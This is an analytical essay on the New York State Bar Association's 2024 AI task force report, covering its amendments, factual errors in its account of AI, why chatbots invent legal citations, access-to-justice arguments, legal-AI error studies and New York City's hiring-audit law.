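# The New York State Bar Association's 2024 Report on Artificial Intelligence: Its Survey of Benefits and Risks

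## The report, its authors and its account of what AI is

The *Report and Recommendations* of the New York State Bar Association's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is an 85-page study of what artificial intelligence (AI) means for lawyers, their clients and the courts. The association is the largest state bar organisation that lawyers join by choice and represents over 74,000 lawyers in more than 100 countries, according to *Jonathan Armstrong is named to the NYSBA AI & Emerging Tech Comittee*, a notice from the firm of one task force member. It can advise its members and argue for new laws, but only the Appellate Division of the state courts can rewrite New York's Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind the state's lawyers.

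Richard Lewis, then the association's president, created the task force in June 2023. *New York State Bar Association Task Force To Address Emerging Policy Challenges* (Alexander, 2023) announced it on 17 July and gave two reasons for it: AI might streamline daily business, and professionals in many fields, including law, had relied on research that turned out to be false. The false research came from generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound on request), particularly OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Lewis later told the trade publication Associations Now, in *Legal Group Sets AI Guidelines* (2024), that task forces take up "the issues that are in our face right now".

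In *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit against an airline in federal court in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers filed judicial opinions that did not exist, with quotations and citations that ChatGPT had produced. When the judge questioned the opinions, the lawyers stood by them. On 22 June 2023 the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which makes lawyers answerable for what they sign. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, and ordered the lawyers to tell their client and the real judges named on the fake opinions about the sanctions. The task force returns to the case several times and describes similar ones, including that of a Colorado lawyer, eighteen months into practice, who used ChatGPT to save a client money and cited cases that did not exist.

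Vivian Wesson, general counsel of the Presbyterian Church's Board of Pensions, chaired the task force. Its fifteen other members included a state judge, two law school deans, professors of law, practising lawyers and an executive at the company Reveal Brainspace. The 2023 announcement lists nobody with a post in computer science. The task force thanks a state assemblyman, his legislative director and an insurance executive for discussions about AI. The members' backgrounds seem better suited to writing about legal ethics than to explaining neural networks.

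In its *Mission Statement* for the task force, the New York State Bar Association asked the members to examine the legal, social and ethical impact of AI on the profession, including the effects on access to justice and privacy, and to "suggest legislation to govern effective and responsible AI use". The members reviewed several bills but endorsed none of the pending ones.

The report has five parts: an account of AI and its history, a survey of benefits and risks, a long treatment of the effects on legal practice, an overview of legislation with recommendations, and a chart of guidelines that goes through the professional rules one by one. In the draft, the four main recommendations come to this:

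1. The association should adopt the guidelines and set up a standing section or committee to keep them current.
2. It should put the education of judges, lawyers, law students and regulators ahead of legislation, so that they can apply existing law to AI.
3. Legislatures should identify the risks that existing law does not address, which will probably take long hearings and expert studies.
4. Lawmakers should consider what the law is for when it governs AI, such as expressing social values, protecting them and giving people legal certainty.

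### The draft and the adopted text

Two versions of this report are easy to confuse. The House of Delegates, the association's governing body, received an 84-page version in the New York State Bar Association's *House of Delegates Materials* (2024) for its meeting of 6 April. The widely circulated 85-page PDF is a draft of 2 April whose file name contains both "draft" and "FINAL". According to a notice on the cover, the views are those of the task force alone "unless and until adopted by the House of Delegates".

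The House adopted the report after amending its wording on legislation, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Minutes of House of Delegates Meeting* (2024). In the draft's request that the association "prioritize education over legislation", the House replaced "over" with "in addition to". On page 53, it replaced "Rather than invent new laws to address AI concerns" with "In addition to legislation". These changes had failed as a friendly amendment, which a proposal's sponsors can accept without a vote, but then passed as a formal motion with three abstentions. A further motion added the qualification "if and when determined to be necessary" to the new phrase on page 53. The recommendation on unaddressed risks also changed. Under the draft, new laws "may be crafted" once legislatures had found such risks. The amended text gives regulators a role in finding them too, and provides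 that new laws and regulations "should be crafted".

This was a substantive change. On 1 April, Lewis (2024) argued in *Tackling Today's Volatile Issues* that AI presents more sophisticated versions of problems that court rules already cover, and that the profession should work out which existing protections to stress "rather than create new laws". Five days later, the House restored new laws as an option.

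The amendments changed only pages 9, 53 and 54, leaving the task force's draft account of AI and survey of benefits and risks intact. No clean copy of the adopted text appears to be available, so readers have to combine the draft with the minutes to get its wording. Many summaries don't do this; the National Law Review, for example, printed the draft recommendations and linked to the draft. The association's press release, *New York State Bar Association Warns That AI Must Not Compromise Attorney-Client* (Alexander, 2024), is closer to the adopted text on legislation, which it says "may become necessary". It is less precise on the guidelines, stating that lawyers should disclose to clients when they use AI in a case, whereas the guideline only asks them to "consider" a statement in the engagement letter that they may use it.

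The standing committee that followed the task force is listed as "Artificial Intelligence" in the New York State Bar Association's *Standing Committees 2025-2026* (2025). Wesson was chairing it, under the longer name Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, when Melnitsky (2026) interviewed her in March 2026 for *Sharing Our Memories*. Her main worry by then was how to train young lawyers to think like lawyers if "all they can do is query ChatGPT". The association's *Mission Statement* for the committee borrows heavily from the task force's and adds "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The committee's five lines of work are AI tools for access to justice, training for the profession, review of existing and proposed laws, ethical AI systems for lawyers, and updates to the guidelines.

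### Definitions

The New York State Bar Association's task force gives several definitions of AI, including Merriam-Webster's: "the capability of a machine to imitate intelligent human behavior". Nearly all of them define AI by comparing machines to people. The task force recognizes the difficulty with this and quotes writers who note that people tend to stop calling an ability intelligence once a computer has it, so the boundary of AI keeps moving.

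Congress defined AI as any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A court advisory committee of judges, lawyers and academics uses this definition in *AI annual report 2025* (2026). Applying the definition does not require deciding whether a task needs intelligence, but a great deal of ordinary software might meet it.

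The breadth of the term "artificial intelligence" has practical consequences for lawyers. Judge Michael Baylson, of the federal court for eastern Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers in his cases to disclose any use of "artificial intelligence" in preparing a filing. The task force asks whether such an order might also cover computer-assisted review, the software litigators use to sort documents before githem to the other side. Judge Brantly Starr in Texas instead named generative AI, a term that fits the problem in *Mata* much more closely.

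The task force explains how AI works by dividing it into three skills. Learning means acquiring data and making rules, called algorithms, that turn the data into usable information. Reasoning means choosing the right algorithm for the situation. Self-correction means tuning the result until it reaches the goal. The task force cites TechTarget's *A guide to artificial intelligence in the enterprise*, an introduction for business readers, for this scheme, which fits chatbots poorly. A neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, is one long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than a set of algorithms to choose from. Learning and correction are the same process, in which a training program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The task force also describes a neural network as "a computer that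 classifies information", but it is software, and classification is only one of its uses.

A final list sorts AI into narrow, general and superintelligent types, according to how much of human ability a system matches or exceeds.

### The timeline

The history runs from Aristotle to ChatGPT, and its main milestones are conventional. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neural network in 1943, Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, and a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956. The Perceptron, an early neural network, followed in 1958. Progress then fell short of the promises, and governments and companies cut their support from 1974 to 1980, a period that people in the field call an "AI winter". Interest revived in the 1980s, partly because industry had adopted expert systems, which are programs built from rules supplied by human specialists.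 A second winter lasted until the mid-1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlexNet, an image-recognition network, appeared in 2012. Mirella Lapata, a professor at Edinburgh, calls AlexNet "the first lesson that scale really matters", because computing power and size had begun to matter more than hand-coded knowledge.

This account of AI is sound as an outline, but several details are wrong, and the sourcing helps explain why. Of its 47 endnotes, 24 cite either the TechTarget guide or a single explainer in the magazine *Computerworld*. Turing's 1950 paper is one of the few primary sources. Several cross-references that should point to the TechTarget guide instead point to note 1, an article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

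The task force wrongly names the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) as the sponsor of the Dartmouth workshop. The Rockefeller Foundation funded it, and DARPA's forerunner was founded in 1958, after the workshop. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in his funding proposal, asked for $13,500 for two months, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Robert Morison of the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks, which he called "a modest gamble", while IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND helped their own researchers to attend. The task force also dates McCarthy's term to 1955 on page 14 and to 1956 on page 19. The earlier year is right, because Morison's reply to the proposal is dated 30 November 1955.

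The passage under the heading "Theseus: Remote-Controlled Mouse (1950)" is about Turing and does not mention the mouse. Claude Shannon, the pioneer of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, built Theseus, a mechanical mouse that could learn its way through a maze. The task force calls the Turing test the first step towards machine learning. That would have been a fair description of Shannon's mouse, but the test involves no learning. As *A Brief History of AI* explains, an interrogator holds written conversations with an unseen human and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Researchers have since found that language models such as GPT-4 pass.

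A similar mix-up occurs under the heading "Introduction of Generative Adversarial Networks (2014)". In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes fakes and another tries to tell them from the real thing, and each improves by competing with the other. The text under the heading describes none of this and is instead about GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and the transformer is a separate design that Google researchers published in 2017, so a reader who trusts the heading will get both the technique and the date wrong.

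### Next-word prediction and invented cases

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text. The task force borrows *Computerworld*'s blunt description of such models as "next word prediction engines". This is a fair account of the mechanism, and it largely explains *Mata*.

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. It repeats this across a vast body of writing. Later, when someone types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of an answer. The software adds one of the likely tokens to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer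 is complete.

Suppose a lawyer asks for a case in which a court excused a late claim against an airline. The model has processed many thousands of citations, which follow a very regular form: a surname, "v.", a company name, a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. If the right case is famous, its details recur throughout the training text, and the correct tokens get nearly all the probability. If the case is obscure or does not exist, the probability spreads over many surnames and numbers, and the model still picks from them without looking anything up. Each choice fits the ones before it, so the result looks like a citation.

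Small chances of error also compound. If a citation takes eight tokens, and the model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right when the earlier ones are right, the chance of a fully correct citation is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 per cent. Asking the chatbot whether the case is real is a weak check, because the same process produces the reply.

The New York State Bar Association report's best explanation of why chatbots produce false output is in its survey of benefits, where the task force quotes guidance that the courts of England and Wales issued to judges in December 2023. According to the guidance, public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases" but generate the combination of words that the model predicts is most likely. In the chapter on AI, the task force confuses this with the separate problem of models learning from biased or incomplete data.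 Bad data does cause errors, but a model that had learned only from accurate law reports could still invent a case. Later the task force calls "hallucination", the usual term for this kind of false output, "a euphemism for a lie". But a lie requires an intention to deceive, and next-word prediction can produce a false citation without one.

The task force also wrongly lists GPT-4 as an "open" model, alongside BLOOM, which anyone can download. The error matters for client confidentiality. A law firm can run BLOOM on its own computers without sending client documents to anyone else, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights, so a firm using that model had to send its text to an outside company's servers.

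The task force also mistakenly writes that "prompt engineering", the craft of wording requests well, "trains the model" for a particular industry or organisation. A prompt changes the text from which the model makes its predictions but leaves its weights as they were. Depending on the product and its terms, the company behind the chatbot may store the conversation and use it afterwards to train a later version. The task force gets this right further on. On page 35 it warns that data typed into ChatGPT "may be used for training purposes", and on pages 53 and 54 it advises lawyers to find out whether a system keeps prompts for that use, and mentions closed systems that do not.

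The chapter also quotes a description of a language model as a system that "just babbles" until a prompt gives it some context. As of December 2026, this description is a poor guide to what these systems can do. The strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

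## Efficiency and access to justice: the benefits claimed and the AI divide

The task force introduces its survey of benefits and risks as a "cost benefit analysis that goes beyond the media hype". It lists benefits and risks separately, without estimating hours saved, errors avoided or money spent, and never weighs any benefit against a risk.

The New York State Bar Association's task force sorts the benefits into nine groups:

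| Group | One of the examples |
| --- | --- |
| General benefits | People without lawyers get legal guidance |
| Healthcare and longevity | Doctors monitor patients at home through wearable devices |
| Ethical AI development | Software finds and corrects human bias in decisions |
| Health and public safety | Sensors predict when a bridge needs maintenance |
| Quality of life | Netflix and Spotify tailor their recommendations |
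| Science and space | DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Environment | Drones with image recognition monitor endangered species |
| Education | Learning platforms adjust to a student's pace |
| Economy | Farmers raise yields and cut waste |

Under general benefits, the task force claims that AI performs repetitive tasks efficiently, reduces human error, increases efficiency and augments human intelligence. It gives no source for any of these claims, and the first and third are nearly the same. Whether AI reduces error depends heavily on the kind of AI. Software that sorts documents for a lawsuit may well miss fewer relevant ones than a tired lawyer, but a chatbot that invents a case adds a new kind of error. The task force reports on the same page that popular chatbots got most legal questions wrong.

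The sourcing for the other groups is uneven. The report supports its claim that AI corrects human bias with a page from the software company SAP called "How AI Can End Bias", and its claim about high-paying new jobs with a ZipRecruiter salary page for prompt engineers. One of the few numbers, that six in ten companies use biometric authentication, measures how common the technology is but not whether it benefits anyone. Several of these benefits also appear later in the list of risks.

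Access to justice is the benefit closest to the association's own work, and the task force argues it at length on both sides.

### The size of the justice gap

The justice gap is the difference between the legal help people need and the help they get. On page 20 the task force writes that representation in a civil matter is beyond the reach of 92 per cent of the 50 million Americans with incomes below 125 per cent of the poverty line. It cites *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) by the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid organisations. The study found instead that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of the civil legal problems that affected them substantially, so the figure is a share of problems, not of people. The task force gets this almost right on page 40, where it omits only the restriction to substantial problems.

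People in the survey sought legal help for only 25 per cent of their substantial problems. The figure was not much higher, at 32 per cent, among people with incomes at least four times the poverty line, so money is probably only part of the reason people don't seek help. Some may not realise that the law could help them when a benefit stops or a landlord won't make repairs. The task force suggests chatbots could help here, because they may "let people know if they even have a legal issue".

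People who do ask for help often don't get enough. Organisations that the Legal Services Corporation funds receive about 1.9 million eligible requests a year. They turn away 49 per cent and fully resolve 56 per cent of the rest. They therefore fully resolve about 29 per cent of all requests (0.51 × 0.56), and the other 71 per cent, some 1.4 million problems, get too little help or none. *LSC says $2 billion needed*, a more recent statement about the Corporation's budget request, still gives both the 92 and the 49 per cent figures.

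The task force also writes that 5 billion people have unmet justice needs, a figure from the World Justice Project, a research organisation. This category is much broader than people who need a lawyer. The organisation's report *The Global Justice Gap* puts the number of people with unmet civil or administrative justice needs at 1.4 billion. Most of the others lack things like identity papers, title to their homes or a formal work contract, which a chatbot can't issue.

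### The case that AI narrows the gap

Most parties to civil cases in state and local courts have no lawyer. The task force therefore asks whether they would be better off with a chatbot than with nobody, which is a much easier standard to meet than matching a lawyer.

Suppose someone who speaks little English receives court papers on a Friday evening. A chatbot can translate the papers, put the legal language into plain words and explain what kind of case it is. It is available at any hour, whereas finding a lawyer might take days, weeks or months. If the person contacts a legal aid office, another chatbot can ask the screening questions, gather the basic facts and sort the request by type, which now takes much staff time. The office might also offer an online guide that leads people step by step through a divorce or a claim against a landlord. When a lawyer takes the case, AI can summarise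 the documents and draft a complaint in minutes instead of hours. The lawyer still has to check the draft, but could handle more clients in a week.

The task force writes that some legal services organisations already run such systems and have found generative AI to be "a game-changer when it comes to client intake". It doesn't name the organisations, and these pages have no endnotes. Endnotes elsewhere in the report identify DoNotPay, a company that offered automated help with traffic tickets and won an American Bar Association award in 2020. In September 2024, five months after the report came out, the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's.

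### The case that AI widens it

The task force takes the phrase "two-tiered legal system" from a blog post, but the more serious source in its endnotes is *Access to A.I. Justice* (2022), an article by the law professor Drew Simshaw. Simshaw describes several ways two tiers could arise. Poor people might have to make do with inferior AI. Expensive law firms might be the only ones able to use legal AI well. Or AI might change very little, so that some people can still afford legal help and others can't.

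The task force cites Simshaw for the worry about inferior AI, but it says more about the advantage of expensive firms. Companies that build legal AI want customers who can pay, and many firms are spending millions of dollars on it. Accurate answers also depend on databases such as Westlaw and Lexis, which charge for access. Legal aid offices have little money to prepare for AI and could fall further behind.

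People who try to use AI on their own face other obstacles. Some have no computer or reliable internet connection, can't pay the fees, or struggle with written English. Asking a chatbot a useful question takes skill, particularly when the person doesn't know which facts matter legally. Legal problems also overlap. A chatbot might correctly advise a tenant to show a landlord proof of extra income, without asking whether the tenant would lose a benefit because of that income.

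The task force adds that many underserved people distrust the law and legal institutions, and survey evidence supports this. The National Law Review's *The Justice Gap in Practice* (2026) cites an Equal Justice Works poll of 1,613 Americans, in which nearly eight in ten considered the legal system unfair. In the Legal Services Corporation's survey, 39 per cent of low-income people believed they could use the civil legal system to protect their rights, compared with 59 per cent of people with higher incomes. It's less clear that distrust keeps people away from AI, since someone wary of courts and lawyers might be more willing to ask a chatbot.

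Using a chatbot instead of a lawyer can also mean going without attorney-client privilege. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* describes the case of Bradley Heppner, a former chief executive who used a chatbot to work out defence strategies during a fraud investigation. In 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that the privilege did not protect the resulting documents. Heppner could presumably afford lawyers, but someone who has only a chatbot has no privileged conversations, and better advice from the chatbot would not change that.

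### The landlord and the tenant

The task force illustrates the AI divide mainly with a landlord-tenant dispute. It argues that landlords would probably use AI to bring more enforcement actions, while tenants would probably have no AI to help them respond. AI would then make legal services more available to the "haves" and leave the "have nots" worse off than before.

The mechanism is plausible because eviction papers are repetitive, which makes them easy to automate, and a landlord with many flats can spread the cost of the software over many cases. A tenant has one case, usually has only days to answer it, and may lose without a hearing if they don't. More filings would also reduce the share of tenants who get legal help. If landlords in a county file 1,000 cases a month and legal aid lawyers can take 300, 30 per cent of the tenants get a lawyer. If AI enables the landlords to file 2,000,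 the same lawyers can help only 15 per cent.

But the task force offers no evidence that landlords are filing more cases because of AI. AI can help with drafting, but landlords must still pay court fees, wait for hearing dates and have a legal ground such as unpaid rent. AI would make the most difference for claims that were previously too small to be worth a lawyer's time.

The assumption that tenants would have no AI has not held up well. The Daily Journal's *California's legal system is sleepwalking into an AI crisis* describes people without lawyers routinely filing AI-drafted papers in California's eviction and family courts. Landlords' lawyers also make mistakes with AI. The task force's section on professional duties mentions a California eviction law firm that a court fined $999 for submitting hallucinated cases. Both sides of an eviction may now have AI, so the harder question is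 whether the tenant's version is good enough and whether the tenant can tell when it's wrong.

### How often AI gets the law wrong

The task force warns that generative AI may make it easier for people without lawyers to find an answer but harder to find the correct one. Its main evidence is a single test in which language models were wrong about a court's core ruling at least 75 per cent of the time. For this it cites *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary on the website of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The task force's remark about "special risks" for people who can't afford a lawyer is nearly word for word from Bloomberg Law's *Popular AI Chatbots Found to Give Error-Ridden Legal Answers* (2024), which the report doesn't cite.

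In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and wrote 14 kinds of question about them. The easy questions were whether a case existed or who wrote the opinion, and harder ones were whether two cases agreed or what a case had decided. Where a database held the right answer, the researchers compared the model's answer with it.

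No such database existed for questions about a court's central holding, so the researchers asked each question twice, with a setting that makes the model's answers vary. If the two answers contradicted each other, at least one had to be wrong. This method missed cases where a model gave the same wrong answer twice, so the result is a minimum.

In January 2024 the researchers had results for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. By late April, after the task force had finished, they had added GPT-4 and run more than 800,000 queries in total. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58 per cent of the time and Llama 2 88 per cent. The minimum error rate on questions about a case's central holding was now 63 per cent. When asked whether two cases agreed, the models did about as well as random guessing.

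The pattern of errors matters for the justice gap. The models did best on famous Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from trial courts, where most people's disputes begin and end. They were overconfident and tended to answer as if false premises were true. When Dahl and colleagues asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled cases it had never overruled, the models often gave a year. A tenant who asks which law allows withholding rent could easily get the name of a law whether or not one applies. The researchers concluded that the risks were highest for the people who stood to gain the most.

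This is good evidence about the chatbots of early 2024, but the models had to answer from memory, and the questions covered federal cases rather than, say, New York housing law. A follow-up, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, examined paid legal products that search a database of legal documents and then give the results to the model. These made fewer errors than GPT-4 alone, but the tools from LexisNexis and Practical Law still gave wrong information more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's more than 34 per cent. For 2024, at least, this supports the idea of two tiers, because the better tools were the ones that law firms paid for, although they weren't reliable either.

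General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a July 2025 experiment by Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who had recently argued a case before the Supreme Court. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents and had it answer the questions the justices had asked. He concluded that a "robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". This is one lawyer's opinion about one case, but it suggests that the 2024 error rates are a poor guide to current models. Opus 4 was also a general-purpose model that did not require a law firm's budget. However, it worked from briefs and precedents that professionals had put together, which a tenant usually lacks.

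### AI in legal aid offices

When the first Stanford results came out, Above the Law's *Journalists Figure Out This Morning That ChatGPT Screws Up Legal Questions* (2024) argued that they missed the more promising route to access to justice. A tool cheap enough for someone who can't hire a lawyer would be "set up to fail", but a professionally vetted tool could lighten the work of lawyers who take cases free or at low cost. On this view, AI would help the poor mainly by giving their lawyers more time.

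The New York State Bar Association has since taken a similar position. On 16 January 2026 its House of Delegates adopted the *Report and Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026). A committee prepared the report after surveying the state's legal services sector and holding a hearing in May 2025. Most of the 206 survey respondents knew something about AI, but only a small fraction used it in their daily work. Inaccurate results were the most common concern, at 67 per cent, followed by ethics at 53 per cent and privacy at 51 per cent. Two-thirds of respondents wanted training.

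The survey also gives some support to Simshaw's worry about expensive firms. Respondents most often used ChatGPT, and very few used products made for lawyers. This concerned the committee because public tools may lack the safeguards for client data that business versions have. Its summary of the hearing again lists "digital divides" among the risks. The committee drafted the report with Microsoft Copilot, which analysed the testimony and survey data under human supervision.

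The committee recommends that offices begin with internal work such as research, drafting and administration, where a person already checks the result. The association's announcement, *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations* (Melnitsky, 2026), also says that tools for clients should come later, under a clear policy and human oversight. The committee wants those tools to work in several languages, pass difficult cases to a person and have an offline alternative.

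This advice is sensible for an office that is responsible for what it tells its clients. It does less for the people whom legal aid offices turn away, who can already use ChatGPT without any of these protections.

### People who represent themselves with AI

Many people without lawyers evidently use AI to write court documents. Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The share it flagged rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in 2026, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test the study relied on included no legal text, and that AI detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often than writing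 by others. That bias is a serious problem for a study of people without lawyers, many of whom may not be native speakers.

In work published in November 2026, Stanford researchers tried to measure AI drafting more reliably. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged between 10 and 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore compared new complaints with complaints from before ChatGPT and with filings in which judges had found invented citations, where AI use was almost certain. By this method, the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara County, California, that showed signs of AI drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco. Both figures exclude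 debt collection cases.

The task force correctly predicted that false citations would cost courts time. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that researcher Damien Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions worldwide on hallucinated material, some 90 per cent of them from 2025. Courts had little time to spare; conference speakers quoted in Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings. But Judge Braswell, interviewed for *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, and many colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even though there are more of them.

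Some of the new lawsuits reverse the landlord example, with individuals using AI to bring cases and institutions having to pay to answer them. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) describes a wave of suits by people without lawyers against the companies that collect mortgage payments. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, lawyers at Stradley Ronon advise companies to assess such claims early to control costs. These accounts come largely from lawyers who defend companies. They show that AI has made it easier to sue, but a suit full of fabricated citations and discredited arguments may leave the homeowner no better off.

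### What would settle the dispute

The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Optimists compare a tenant who has a chatbot with one who has nothing, while those who warn of a two-tier system compare the tenant with the landlord. Both could be right if AI helps tenants write better answers but helps landlords even more. The optimists' case is stronger for an uncontested divorce or an application for benefits, where there is no opponent with better software.

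Evidence is missing on what happens to people who use AI for legal help. Counts of AI-drafted filings and tests of whether a model knows the holding of a federal case can't show whether AI improves access to justice. A court could randomly assign tenants who receive eviction papers to the usual leaflet, a general chatbot, a tool that legal aid lawyers have vetted, or the vetted tool with a lawyer on call. Researchers would then record who answered on time, who lost by default, who raised a valid defence and who was still in the home a year later. They would need separate results for tenants with poor English or no reliable internet, because an improvement in the average could hide a widening gap among tenants.

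Such a trial would still miss any rise in the number of cases landlords bring. To detect one, researchers would have to follow many counties as landlords adopt AI at different times, and check whether eviction filings, default judgments and the share of tenants with a lawyer change afterwards.

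## Bias, privacy, deepfakes and jobs

The New York State Bar Association's task force puts several uses of AI on both of its lists, without cross-references between them.

| Use of AI | Entry under benefits | Entry under risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making decisions about people | Finds and corrects human bias | Perpetuates and amplifies bias |
| Collecting personal data | Tailors shopping and medical care | Invades privacy and enables surveillance |
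| Biometrics | Lets companies verify identity | Makes deepfakes more believable |
| Automating routine work | Frees employees for more valuable work | Causes unemployment and loss of skills |
| Analysing financial markets | Gives businesses strategic insight | Could help traders manipulate markets |

Both entries can be true, because a system may help its owner and harm someone else. But the task force doesn't say what determines whether a system helps or harms.

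### How AI picks up bias

The task force bases its claim that AI corrects human bias on the page from SAP, which sells software to personnel departments. It has better evidence that AI amplifies bias: a study of racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics, a *Scientific American* article about police face recognition that can't tell Black people apart, and a news report of a Black Uber Eats driver who won a payout over racially biased AI checks.

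The survey mentions crime prediction only as a benefit, although its source is a University of Chicago article headed "Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance, but reveals bias in police response". The task force notes in its appendix that the European Union's AI Act allows predictive policing only under strict rules.

A program can produce biased output even if nobody writes a biased rule. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, but the police patrol one twice as heavily, so they record 40 offences there and 20 in the other. A program that learns from these records will predict twice as much crime in the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood. If the police then assign patrols by the prediction, next month's records will seem to confirm it, because the number of recorded offences depends on where the police patrol.

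Hiring software can go wrong in the same way if it learns from the past decisions of managers who preferred men. Deleting applicants' sex from the data may not help, because a women's college or a career break can stand in for it. Face recognition often has a different problem. If the training photographs include few dark-skinned faces, the program makes more mistakes telling them apart.

Still, the optimists have a point, because an employer can run thousands of applications through a program, count the results by group and adjust the program. This is much harder to do with a manager's judgment. It is less clear whether employers actually do it, which New York City has been testing since July 2023.

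### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The task force wrote in 2024 that there was no data on whether the law worked. It also wrote that the audit must check for biases "whether intentional or unintentional", which overstates how thorough the audit is.

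The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

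For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large disparities among the top scorers. An employer who interviews only the top 5 per cent might interview almost no women, even if half the women score above the median.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public register. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

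This gap doesn't prove that most companies broke the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, so one who says that a recruiter always makes the final decision may not need an audit.

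Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53 per cent reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The rest are less reassuring than they look, because 83 per cent of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 women applied without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, counting them would lower the women's selection rate to 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

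The researchers found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to one group, a deliberately extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. An employer may rely on an audit that pools other companies' data, even if it includes little or none of the employer's own. When there is too little real data, the law permits test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those audits gave job applicants no information about the tool.

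In an audit published in December 2025, the State Comptroller called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The department agreed to carry out most of the auditors' recommendations.

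WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, but the law it enforces still mainly requires employers to publish numbers. Illinois has gone further by amending its Human Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions as well as require notice. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe these amendments, which have been in force since January 2026.

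So far, the evidence does not support SAP's optimism. Auditors can measure bias in software, but the New York audits often measured it badly, and the law did not require employers to correct any bias the audits found.

### Personal data and surveillance

Better audits would need more data on applicants' race and sex, which some people have good reasons to withhold. The same data could help an employer discriminate.

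The task force warns that AI systems can aggregate "vast amounts of personal data" and that governments and companies already use AI for "comprehensive surveillance and social control". The academic article it cites for the second claim is probably less one-sided than the claim itself, judging by its title, which includes the words "why we (might) need them".

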